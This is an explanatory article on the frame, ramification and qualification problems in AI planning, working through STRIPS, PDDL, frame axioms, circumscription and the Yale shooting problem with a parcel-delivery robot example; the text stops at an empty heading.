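# The frame, ramification and qualification problems as the cost of specifying tasks to general planners

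## What a general planner has to be told

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes an initial state, a set of action descriptions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A general planner does this for any goal and any actions that its input language can express, whether the task is to run an elevator or to restack blocks on a table. Because of this generality, someone has to describe the world in which the actions take place before the search can start. The frame, ramification and qualification problems make that description hard to complete.

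### One search procedure, many descriptions

Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, recalls that early AI researchers wrote the knowledge a program needed into its code by hand, and that the programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. In response, researchers turned increasingly after the 1980s to general solvers, which are algorithms for whole classes of well-defined mathematical problems. A planner is one such algorithm. It has to handle every problem that fits its model, and it needs no training on a new one.

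Programmers write the search procedure once. For each new world, a person supplies the actions and the *fluents*, which are the facts that can change. For each new task in that world, they supply an initial state and a goal. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, count this among the main attractions of the approach, since a user writes only a model of the problem and can change it without changing the solver. The engineer still has to recognise the structure of the world.

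In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) split intelligence into an *epistemological* part, a representation of the world from which the solution follows, and a *heuristic* part, the mechanism that finds the solution. In their view, most AI work up to then had gone into the heuristic part. To isolate the epistemological part, they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that does no searching. The experimenter gives it a proof that some strategy will reach the goal, and the program checks the steps and carries out the strategy if the proof holds. Even without the search, someone still has to describe the problem to the program. McCarthy and Hayes considered that description adequate only if it follows logically from the sentences in the machine that a certain strategy will solve the problem.

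A learning agent can work with less information than a planner. Chen and colleagues rank five levels of access that an agent may have to its environment. At the lowest level, the agent has a single run and observes only the states and rewards it encounters. At higher levels, it can restart after each episode or sample outcomes from a simulator. At the highest level, planning, the agent has the complete rules for how the environment changes, in a structured form that the search can exploit. A robot that learns by trial and error may discover that vases slide off parcels, but a planner can't discover this if the description omits it, because the search uses only what the description contains.

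### The planning problem as a tuple

The standard format for such descriptions goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. They observed that a robot that moves about and rearranges objects needs a far richer model of its world than a program that solves puzzles. STRIPS stored this model as a set of logical statements. It described each action by a precondition, an *add list* of statements that become true, and a *delete list* of statements that may no longer be true.

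Later versions replaced the logical statements with plain facts. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the definition in its now usual form, in which a STRIPS planning problem is a tuple (F, I, A, G):

- F is a finite set of fluents.
- I ⊆ F is the initial state, that is, the set of fluents that are true at the start.
- A is a finite set of actions, and each action *a* has three sets of fluents: its preconditions Pre(*a*), its add list Add(*a*) and its delete list Del(*a*).
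- G ⊆ F is the goal, the set of fluents that must be true at the end.

A state is the set of fluents that are true in it. Every fluent outside the set counts as false, a convention called the *closed-world assumption*. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Performing it removes the fluents on its delete list from the state and adds those on its add list, while every other fluent keeps its value. A *plan* is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ such that *a*₁ is applicable in I, each later action is applicable in the state that the previous action produces, and the final state contains all of G.

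Classical planning, as this setting is called, also assumes that every action has exactly one possible outcome in each state and that the planner is given the complete initial state. Klassen and colleagues point out that the standard assumptions exclude other actors and outside events, so only the plan's actions change the state.

### A parcel, a door and a vase

Suppose a robot must bring a parcel from a store to an office. A door separates the two rooms, and a vase is standing on the parcel. Seven fluents describe this world: robot-in-office, parcel-in-office, vase-in-office, vase-on-parcel, holding-parcel, door-open and lamp-on. Because there are only two rooms, a thing is in the store if its location fluent is false. At the start everything is in the store, the door is closed, the lamp is off and the robot's hands are empty, so I = {vase-on-parcel}. The goal is G = {parcel-in-office}.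 The robot has eight actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | not door-open | door-open | none |
| close-door | door-open | none | door-open |
| go-to-office | door-open, not robot-in-office, not holding-parcel | robot-in-office | none |
| go-to-store | door-open, robot-in-office, not holding-parcel | none | robot-in-office |
| set-vase-aside | vase-on-parcel, not holding-parcel, not robot-in-office, not parcel-in-office | none | vase-on-parcel |
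| lift-parcel | not holding-parcel, not robot-in-office, not parcel-in-office | holding-parcel | none |
| carry-parcel-to-office | holding-parcel, door-open, not robot-in-office | robot-in-office, parcel-in-office | none |
| put-parcel-down | holding-parcel | none | holding-parcel |

Both go actions require empty hands, because if the robot could walk through the door holding the parcel, go-to-office would have to move the parcel too. A separate action, carry-parcel-to-office, covers that case.

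Several preconditions in the table require a fluent to be false. The strict definition does not allow this, since Pre(*a*) contains only fluents that must be true, and Klassen and colleagues list negative preconditions among their extensions to it. The extension is small, and a modeller can avoid it by adding a complementary fluent, hands-empty, which lift-parcel deletes and put-parcel-down adds, and doing the same for the door and for the locations of the robot and parcel.

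The shortest plan has three steps: open-door, lift-parcel and carry-parcel-to-office. The first two can be done in either order. Two steps cannot be enough, because only carry-parcel-to-office adds the goal fluent, it needs both door-open and holding-parcel, and no single action brings about both. When the plan ends, the robot is in the office, still holding the parcel, and the door is open. Seven fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 states, 64 of which contain parcel-in-office, and by the definition all 64 are equally good endings.

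Logicians often describe the same process in the *situation calculus*. In the notation of *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), S₀ is the situation before any action, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. A situation is a history of actions, not a snapshot of the world, as Raymond Reiter insisted in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997). The plan above therefore ends in do(carry-parcel-to-office, do(lift-parcel, do(open-door, S₀))).

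The planner needs no knowledge of parcels to find these steps. Many planners estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, commonly one that ignores all delete lists, so that whatever becomes true stays true. In the initial state three actions are applicable: open-door, lift-parcel and set-vase-aside. After open-door or lift-parcel, the easier problem takes two more steps. After set-vase-aside it still takes three. Because moving the vase doesn't lower the estimate, a search that follows the estimate will try the door and the parcel first. Geffner stresses that planners can compute such estimates for any state of any problem, straight from the problem's description, which is why the field calls them domain-independent.

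The search is still hard. Geffner notes that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case. Chen and colleagues give an even higher complexity, EXPSPACE-complete, for descriptions whose actions contain variables, because a short description can then stand for an enormous number of facts and actions. Programmers therefore have a hard problem to solve, but they can use the resulting planner for every task. The description, however, is specific to its world, and a better search algorithm can't supply anything it leaves out.

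### Domain file and problem file

Since 1998 planners have had a standard input language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), was written for a planning competition. It restricts the language to the "physics" of a domain, which covers its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. The competition committee left out "advice", meaning hints about which actions to use for which goals, to keep individual planners' conventions out of the shared problems. It conceded that most planners of the day needed advice. A person therefore often had to help with the search too, so the division of labour in 1998 was less clean than the definitions suggest.

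A PDDL description has two parts. The *domain file* contains the predicates and actions, and many tasks can share it. The *problem file* contains the objects, initial state and goal of a single task. The standard allows both parts in one file, but most planners require two, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. Actions in a domain file usually have variables. Chen and colleagues give the example of an action that moves a thing *x* from one place to another. From it, a planner derives one concrete action for a dog going from the bedroom to the kitchen, and others for the other objects in the problem file. F and A in the tuple therefore depend on both files, while I and G come from the problem file alone.

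The parcel world is small enough to do without variables. One of its actions, followed by the complete problem file, looks like this:

```
(:action carry-parcel-to-office
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (holding-parcel) (door-open)
                     (not (robot-in-office)))
  :effect (and (robot-in-office) (parcel-in-office)))

(define (problem deliver-parcel)
  (:domain parcel-world)
  (:init (vase-on-parcel))
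  (:goal (parcel-in-office)))
```

A PDDL action lists the fluents it makes false among its effects, with "not" in front of each, instead of in a delete list. Any fluent that the initial state omits is false.

To set a new task, a user can replace the last line and run the planner again, but this does not work for every task. With lamp-on as the goal, a planner can at best report that no plan exists, because no action in the domain switches the lamp. The user also cannot state the goal of keeping the vase in one piece, because the domain has no fluent for breakage.

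The two files are still used even when the solver is not a conventional planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave language models 360 new tasks from eight competition domains and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Gemini was given a domain file and a problem file, along with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes.

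In a second test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the files with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which treats a name like "vase-on-parcel" as an arbitrary label anyway. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231. They conclude that the models still draw on the meaning of the names, though some of their success may also come from prior exposure to well-known domains, since Gemini recognised four of the eight domains even with the names replaced. Either way, a language model can use knowledge that nobody wrote into the files, while a conventional planner has only what the files list.

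### Three questions for whoever writes the table

By the definition above, the three-step plan is correct. It is correct relative to the table, however, and the table is only a model. Nilsson and Fikes already told their readers to keep an operator, which the program applies to a world model while planning, distinct from the routine whose execution moves the robot. Nothing in the formalism guarantees that the routine will do what the operator's lists promise. For the description to be complete, its writer must settle three questions about every action:

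- What does the action leave unchanged? Opening the door does not switch on the lamp, and the *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating all such non-effects without a separate sentence for each action and each fluent.
- What does the action change indirectly? The row for carry-parcel-to-office does not mention the vase, yet a vase on a parcel travels with it, and the *ramification problem* is the difficulty of accounting for such consequences without working them out by hand for every action.
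- What could stop the action from working? The door may be locked, the parcel too heavy or the gripper broken, and the *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all such obstacles in advance.

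## The frame problem, or stating what an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by telephone. The caller would look up the number and then dial it. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and a telephone book and that the other person was at home. They also stated the effect of each step: anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it, and dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because these premises did not rule out the caller losing the telephone while looking up the number, or the other person going out in the meantime.

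McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding statements that looking up a number doesn't change where people are or what they have. They thought these statements "quite ad hoc", and warned that *n* actions and *m* fluents might require *mn* of them. A statement that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged is called a *frame axiom*. The word "frame" comes from a remedy they sketched, in which the programmer attaches fluents to a frame, describes each action by the fluents it changes, and presumes that the rest stay the same.

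### What the effect axioms leave open

The parcel world has the same gap. An *effect axiom* states what an action makes true or false. Here are the facts about the door and the lamp at the start, with the effect axiom for opening the door:

- door-open is false in S₀, and so is lamp-on.
- For every situation *s*, if door-open is false in *s*, then door-open is true in do(open-door, *s*).

It follows that the door is open in do(open-door, S₀). It does not follow in first-order logic that the lamp is still off, although most people would assume so. A sentence follows from a set of premises only if it is true in every *model* of them, meaning every interpretation in which all the premises are true. In one such interpretation, opening the door switches on the lamp, so lamp-on is false in S₀ and true in do(open-door, S₀). All the premises are true there, but "the lamp is off in do(open-door, S₀)"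 is false. The effect axioms for the other seven actions don't rule out this interpretation, because none of them mentions the lamp.

The lamp is irrelevant to delivering the parcel, but without frame axioms the delivery can't be proved either. To show that the robot can lift the parcel after opening the door, the proof must show that its hands are still empty and that both robot and parcel are still in the store. To show that the robot can then carry the parcel, the proof must show that the door is still open and the robot is still in the store. This takes five frame axioms, and without them the proof stops after the first action.

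### Counting the frame axioms

Eight actions and seven fluents make 56 pairs. Carry-parcel-to-office changes two fluents and every other action changes one, so the action changes the fluent in nine pairs. Each of the remaining 47 pairs needs a frame axiom.

| Fluent | Actions that change it | Frame axioms |
|---|---|---|
| robot-in-office | go-to-office, go-to-store, carry-parcel-to-office | 5 |
| parcel-in-office | carry-parcel-to-office | 7 |
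| vase-in-office | none | 8 |
| vase-on-parcel | set-vase-aside | 7 |
| holding-parcel | lift-parcel, put-parcel-down | 6 |
| door-open | open-door, close-door | 6 |
| lamp-on | none | 8 |

The count assumes that each frame axiom is an equivalence, such as "lamp-on is true in do(open-door, *s*) exactly when it is true in *s*". A modeller who writes two axioms for each equivalence, such as one for a lamp that is on and one for a lamp that is off, needs 94 axioms.

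With M actions and N fluents, there are M × N action-fluent pairs. Most actions affect few fluents, so the number of frame axioms is close to M × N, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*. A household robot with 100 actions, 1,000 fluents and five effects per action would need 500 statements of change and 99,500 of non-change. Extending a domain also requires new frame axioms. Adding a breakage fluent to the parcel world would take up to eight, one for each existing action.

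Blanket rules don't solve the problem, because almost any fluent can change under some action. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the rule that anything blue stays blue, which becomes false once the domain includes painting. The modeller therefore has to go through the actions one at a time.

### Computing with non-changes, and knowing what is relevant

A short program could read the table of actions and print all 47 axioms, so the modeller wouldn't have to write them, but a theorem prover would still have to use them. To work out the full state after each step of the three-step plan, it must derive 21 fluent values, seven per step. Only four of these are changes, and each of the other 17 takes an inference to show that the value stayed the same. Most AI programs that work with explicit facts avoid this work by using what the computer scientist Drew McDermott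 named the "sleeping dog" strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as overwriting the facts that an action changes and leaving the rest untouched.

Dennett used the term "frame problem" more broadly, and introduced it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not deduced that the bomb would come out with it. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the consequences of an act before performing it. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still adding to its list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off. Dennett concludes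 that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without first examining each item to check whether it is relevant.

He also denied that this is only the old problem of induction, the question of what past experience justifies us in expecting. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of every act, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves, it would still have to find that one item among all the others before the bomb went off.

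The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). In his view, anything a person believes might be relevant to the consequences of an act, so no one can safely decide in advance which beliefs to ignore. The encyclopedia illustrates how relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is now clear.

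Fodor also doubted that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. How much an action changes therefore depends on which facts one counts.

Sperber and Wilson, an anthropologist and a linguist, answered that nobody reasons by Fodor's standard. Someone choosing a dinner that Granny will like recalls only a few facts about her tastes. They argue that people start with what comes to mind most easily and continue as long as further thought seems worth the effort. They admit that people following this rule will sometimes pursue useless thoughts for too long and drop promising ones.

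Researchers argued heatedly over whether any of this was still the frame problem. Patrick Hayes, who had coined the term with McCarthy, retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, more politely proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem about axioms. For the general problem, he liked McDermott's term, the "prediction problem". Dennett had anticipated this objection. He wrote that if a solution to the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere, the name might better belong to the difficulty that keeps evading solution.

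McCarthy's division is more useful for planning, since a program that prints frame axioms solves the writing problem but does nothing for R1D1. But Dennett has a point, because the difficulty of deciding what is relevant moves to the person who specifies the task. The parcel planner doesn't have to work out what is relevant because it has only seven fluents. The person who chose them had to decide to include the vase and leave out the colour of the walls. Fodor's objection applies to that choice too, since a fluent for whether the robot has performed an even number of actions would change with every action in the table.

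### Persistence by default

A modeller would rather write a single rule, usually called the *common sense law of inertia*, that a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a general axiom implies that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged. If someone adds that the move ends in a pot of paint, the old conclusion remains and contradicts the new conclusion that the colour changes.

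McCarthy and Hayes had sketched a way round this in 1969. They proposed that a program may conclude that something is probably true if it is normally true and is consistent with everything accepted so far. They warned that these ideas might "prove useless". By 1980 several researchers had worked out logics of this kind, called *non-monotonic* because new information can cancel a conclusion. One was *circumscription*, which McCarthy presented in *Circumscription* as a formal version of jumping to the conclusion that the only objects with a certain property are those that can be shown to have it.

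To apply the technique to change, McCarthy introduced a predicate for abnormality and a single axiom:

Holds(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(*f*, *a*, *s*) → Holds(*f*, do(*a*, *s*))

Here Ab(*f*, *a*, *s*) means that something about doing action *a* in situation *s* stops fact *f* from being true. Under the axiom, a fact persists through an action unless Ab holds for that fact, action and situation. Each effect axiom then needs a clause marking the change it causes as abnormal. The modeller circumscribes Ab, which means considering only the *minimal* models of the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion counts as established if it is true in all minimal models.

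This rules out the interpretation in which opening the door switches on the lamp. The axiom carries forward only facts that hold, so "the lamp is off" must itself count as a fact. The lamp's change is then an abnormality that no axiom requires. Another model has all the same abnormalities except that one, so the interpretation is not minimal, and the lamp stays off in every minimal model. The modeller writes one general axiom instead of 47 frame axioms, and marks nine changes. McCarthy (1984) developed the method in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, and in his notes on Dennett the following year he considered the frame problem proper "essentially solved".

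### The Yale shooting problem

In October of that year, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale issued a report with a counterexample. It became widely known through Hanks and McDermott (1986), *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, which won a best-paper award, and through a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and shoots the person with it. The axioms are these:

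1. The person is alive in S₀.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
4. A fact persists through an action unless the two are abnormal together.

The actions in the story produce the situations S₁ = do(load, S₀), S₂ = do(wait, S₁) and S₃ = do(shoot, S₂). No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should be dead in S₃.

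Every model of the axioms contains at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in S₂, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it isn't, the gun became unloaded during the wait, which is abnormal by axiom 4. The next step is to find which models contain only one abnormality.

We get the expected model by working forwards in time. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to whether the person is alive, so we can assume it is normal, and the person is alive in S₁. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S₁. If we assume that waiting is normal too, the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S₂. Axiom 3 then requires an abnormality, and the person is dead in S₃.

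We get a different result if we work backwards from the shot and assume that it is normal with respect to the person being alive. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot be loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun being loaded. No other abnormality is needed, and the person is still alive in S₃.

| | S₀ | S₁, after loading | S₂, after waiting | S₃, after shooting | Abnormality |
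|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | shooting ends being alive |
| Other model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | waiting ends being loaded |

Each model has one abnormality, but not the same one, so neither set of abnormalities contains the other and both models are minimal. Only what is true in both models counts as established. This establishes that the person is alive or dead in S₃, which Hanks and McDermott call considerably weaker than what they had intended. Minimising abnormality limits the number of surprises but ignores when they happen and whether anything caused them, so a gun that unloads itself counts as one abnormality, just as a death by shooting does.

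The parcel plan fails in the same way if the default replaces the 47 frame axioms and carrying moves the parcel only when the door is open. In one minimal model, the delivery succeeds, and the robot and the parcel change rooms. In another, the door falls shut while the robot is lifting the parcel, so the robot and the parcel stay in the store. Apart from the abnormalities the models share, the first has two, the moves of the robot and the parcel, and the second has one, the closing of the door. Neither set contains the other, so minimising abnormalities does not rule out the failed delivery, and the modeller can no longer prove that the plan works.

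Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in two other non-monotonic logics and with a different notation for time, so the problem was not specific to circumscription. They contrasted it with a familiar case in which having two models is appropriate. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, then no conclusion should follow about whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. The shooting story has only one default rule, and everyone agrees on the answer. They concluded that logics of this type could not represent such reasoning. McCarthy accepted that the example was important, but in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) he found the conclusion too general for so little evidence. He suggested that revised axioms might still work, such as axioms that treat causes as things in their own right.

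### Repairs

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun's unloading comes before the shot, so the rule excludes the model with the unloading, and the person dies. The rule suits this story better than others. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed before the shot, one could reasonably assume the gun was no longer loaded. The rule also misleads anyone who reasons back from an observation. If the robot leaves the lamp on, waits twice and then finds it off, the rule places the change in the second wait, although the lamp may just as well have gone out during the first.

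Vladimir Lifschitz changed circumscription itself so that the modeller can specify the order in which abnormalities are minimised, with earlier ones first. Hanks and McDermott granted that this worked on a simple example but thought it gave up the original attraction of one simple rule for every problem. With an adjustable order, the modeller has to know which conclusions are right before choosing the axiom that produces them. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg looked for a more general principle and proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

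Other repairs follow McCarthy's hint about causes. Erik Sandewall gave each fluent a companion condition, *occlusion*, which means that the fluent can change. An action occludes the fluents it affects, and a fluent that isn't occluded keeps its value. The logic must minimise occlusion using the effect axioms alone, before applying persistence. One way to do this is to read each "if" in the list of effects as "if and only if". Shooting then occludes the person's being alive if and only if the gun is loaded, and waiting occludes nothing. Persistence therefore keeps the gun loaded through the wait, which rules out the model where the gun unloads itself, and the shot kills. Raymond Reiter's successor-state axioms use the same reading of "if" within ordinary monotonic logic.

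The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", but says a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Whoever writes the "if and only if" no longer has to list 47 non-changes, but must guarantee that the nine listed changes are the only ones. That guarantee is false in the parcel world, because a vase standing on the parcel goes to the office with it.

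## The STRIPS assumption that unlisted facts do not change

Years before the Yale shooting problem, robot researchers had a working method for persistence without default logic. STRIPS used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The *STRIPS assumption* is the rule that an action changes only the fluents listed among its effects.

### From axioms to an update procedure

In 1969 Cordell Green built a planner around a theorem prover. He gave each predicate an extra argument for the state it applied to, and posed each task as a theorem, such as "there is a state in which box B is at place b". A constructive proof gives a series of actions that leads to such a state, and that series is the plan.

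Green's theorem prover needed frame axioms, such as Nilsson and Fikes's example that objects stay where they are when the robot goes from one place to another. If a later step depended on the position of box B, the prover might have to prove after every move of the robot that the box had not moved. It also mixed the search for useful actions with the search for proof steps about a single state.

Nilsson and Fikes separated reasoning about a state from computing the next one. STRIPS uses its theorem prover only within a single state, for example to check whether an action's precondition follows from it. An "extra-logical mechanism" computes the next state from the action's add and delete lists. To choose an action, the program tries to prove the goal in the current state and treats the unfinished proof as the difference between state and goal. It looks for an action whose add list would let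 the proof continue and makes that action's precondition the next subgoal.

In the journal version of 1971, Nilsson and Fikes tried this on a task in which the robot had to bring together three boxes from three places. STRIPS found a four-step plan: go to the second box, push it to the first, go to the third box, push it to the first. Green's program had solved only a simpler version that needed two actions. But frame axioms were not the only cause of its poor performance. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023) also attributes it to the inefficient proof algorithms of the time and to Green's not having planned any control over their search.

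### The update rule

For states that are sets of fluents, Klassen and colleagues write the rule as follows, where δ(*s*, *a*) is the state after action *a* in state *s*:

δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*) if Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and undefined otherwise.

The backslash means "without the members of". An action is not applicable in a state where its result is undefined. For example, the result of carry-parcel-to-office is undefined in the initial state of the parcel world, because the door is closed and the robot is holding nothing. For a negative precondition, such as "not robot-in-office", the planner checks that the fluent is absent from the state.

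The order of deletion and addition matters if a fluent is on both lists. Suppose the robot pushes a box from place b to place b. The action both deletes and adds "the box is at b". If the deletion happens first, the box ends up at b, but if the addition happens first, it ends up nowhere. Abdulaziz and Lammich put deletions first in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, which formally defines planning languages for a proof-checking program, and they remark that there seems to be agreement on this order.

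Applied to the parcel plan, the rule gives these states:

| Action | Fluents added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | vase-on-parcel |
| open-door | door-open | vase-on-parcel, door-open |
| lift-parcel | holding-parcel | vase-on-parcel, door-open, holding-parcel |
| carry-parcel-to-office | robot-in-office, parcel-in-office | vase-on-parcel, door-open, holding-parcel, robot-in-office, parcel-in-office |

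None of the three actions deletes anything. If the robot then put the parcel down, the rule would remove holding-parcel.

The program writes only the four fluents that change during the plan, and the other 17 values stay in memory without any operation. The modeller also saves effort, because the table of actions omits the 47 non-changes. Adding a fluent for breakage would mean editing only the rows for actions that break or mend something.

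### What the rule takes for granted

The rule computes the right state only under four conditions, and the parcel world can violate each of them.

| Condition | Violation | Computed state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists contain every effect | The robot carries the parcel with the vase on it | vase in the store | vase in the office |
| The initial state is correct and complete | Someone left the door open before the start | door closed | door open |
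| Nobody else acts | A colleague shuts the door while the robot lifts the parcel | door open | door closed |
| Each action has one outcome | The parcel slips out of the gripper | robot holding the parcel | robot's hands empty |

In the first case the plan still reaches its goal, but the computed state is impossible because it has a vase in the store standing on a parcel in the office. The second case comes from the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the modeller didn't know or forgot to write down as false. The planner then begins with open-door, which the robot can't perform on a door that is already open. In the last two cases carry-parcel-to-office fails because one of its preconditions is no longer true when the robot gets to that step. Robots can catch such failures by comparing the world with the expected state as they carry out the plan, which is called execution monitoring.

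The violations can also occur together. De Giacomo and Levesque's *Progression and Regression Using Sensors* describes a robot that opens a door in a building. The robot can conclude that the door will stay open until it closes the door itself only if no one else is in the building. The robot may also lack some facts to begin with, such as the outdoor temperature, which depends on many events it doesn't know about.

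Their remedy is to assume that a fact persists only under a stated condition. While the robot is alone, its own actions determine whether the door is open, and whenever it stands in front of the door, its sensor detects the door's state. A security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can then infer that it is not alone. The modeller has to state the condition for each fluent, which is more work than the plain STRIPS assumption requires but much less than writing frame axioms.

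### Formulas that outlive their truth

A modern STRIPS state contains only atoms, which are simple facts such as "box 1 is at place b". The original program accepted any formula of first-order logic, which could lead it to false conclusions even if an action's add and delete lists contained every change to the atoms.

Suppose someone adds the formula "the parcel is in the office if and only if the vase is" to the parcel world. It is true at the start because both are in the store. The robot sets the vase aside, opens the door, lifts the parcel and carries it to the office. This time the vase stays behind, so the effects listed for carry-parcel-to-office are complete. But if the program deletes only the facts on the lists, the added formula remains. From it and the new fact parcel-in-office, a theorem prover will derive that the vase is in the office. If the state also contains the fact that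 the vase is not in the office, the state is contradictory and the prover can derive anything from it.

The program in Nilsson and Fikes's 1970 note deletes every clause that contains an atom from the delete list, negated or not. They accepted that it would sometimes delete a clause unnecessarily, because they wanted each new state to be consistent if the old one was. But general laws contain such atoms too, so this rule would delete them as well. One of their laws was that an object in one place is not in another, and they assumed that it belongs to every state. Someone therefore has to separate the laws, which are true in every state, from formulas that happen to be true now.

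Facts that follow from other facts needed similar treatment. If the program knows the locations of two boxes and those locations are side by side, it may infer that the boxes are next to each other and store the result. When a box moves, the stored result must be removed. Nilsson and Fikes had the program store each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, and check that those basic facts were all still in the state before using the derived one.

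Vladimir Lifschitz took up the problem in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987) and proved under what conditions the computed states are true descriptions. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a part of Abdulaziz and Lammich's work, contains a version of his theorem whose proof a computer has checked. The initial state must consist of atoms and be correct, with every missing atom in fact false. Then, whenever an action's precondition is true, all of the following must hold:

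- The action is possible.
- Everything on its add list is an atom and is true afterwards.
- Everything that is on its delete list and not on its add list is false afterwards.
- Every other atom keeps its truth value.

If every action meets these conditions, any plan the rule accepts can be carried out, and the final state the rule computes is correct. The last condition is the STRIPS assumption, which is a premise of the theorem. Carry-parcel-to-office violates this assumption when the vase is on the parcel, so the theorem does not apply to the three-step plan.

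### Cheap steps and long searches

When a state is described only by atoms, a planner can check a precondition without a theorem prover. Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that looking a formula up in the list of true atoms gives the same answer as deriving it logically from the state and the closed-world assumption. Lookup saves a lot of time. Nilsson and Fikes report that the original program took between 66 and 123 seconds of processor time on three robot tasks in a model of five connected rooms, and that theorem proving accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of it. They attached little importance to the absolute times because most of the code was interpreted and therefore slow. McCarthy, in *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), understood that the preconditions used in practice were simple enough to need little theorem proving.

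The assumption also reduced the storage needed. A search compares many possible states, and Nilsson and Fikes expected robot models with hundreds of formulas, most of them about walls, doors and rooms that no action changes. They therefore stored the initial state once and described every other state by its additions and deletions. According to De Giacomo and Levesque, many researchers abandoned the situation calculus for STRIPS, arguably because general theorem proving was ineffective. The lists later helped guide the search too. The estimate that ignores all delete lists needs each action's effects in that form.

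The original search was well directed but did not look for the shortest plan. In one of the three tasks, the robot had to turn on a light switch that it could reach only from a box. STRIPS had the robot climb onto the box, climb off, push the box to the switch and climb on again. Every action the program applied during its search ended up in the plan, including the useless first climb.

Finding a plan remains hard even when each step takes little computation. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Planning is in PSPACE because a program can guess a plan one action at a time and remember only the current state and the number of steps so far. (A standard theorem shows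 that a program can avoid the guessing by using modestly more memory.) Planning is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because STRIPS actions can simulate any computation that uses this much memory, with fluents representing the contents of the memory cells.

Some planning problems with short descriptions have only very long plans. For example, a problem might have 20 switches in a row, all off, and one action per switch. An action is possible only if its switch is off and all earlier switches are on. It turns its switch on and all earlier ones off. The switches then behave like the digits of a binary counter. Exactly one action is possible in every state but the last, and turning all the switches on takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps.

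Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect per action, the exact difficulty was still open in 2026. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (2026) examines how long the shortest plans can become in this case. If every solvable problem of this kind has a plan of polynomial length, a computer can check a proposed plan in polynomial time, so the restricted problem is in the easier class NP.

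### Pollock's objection

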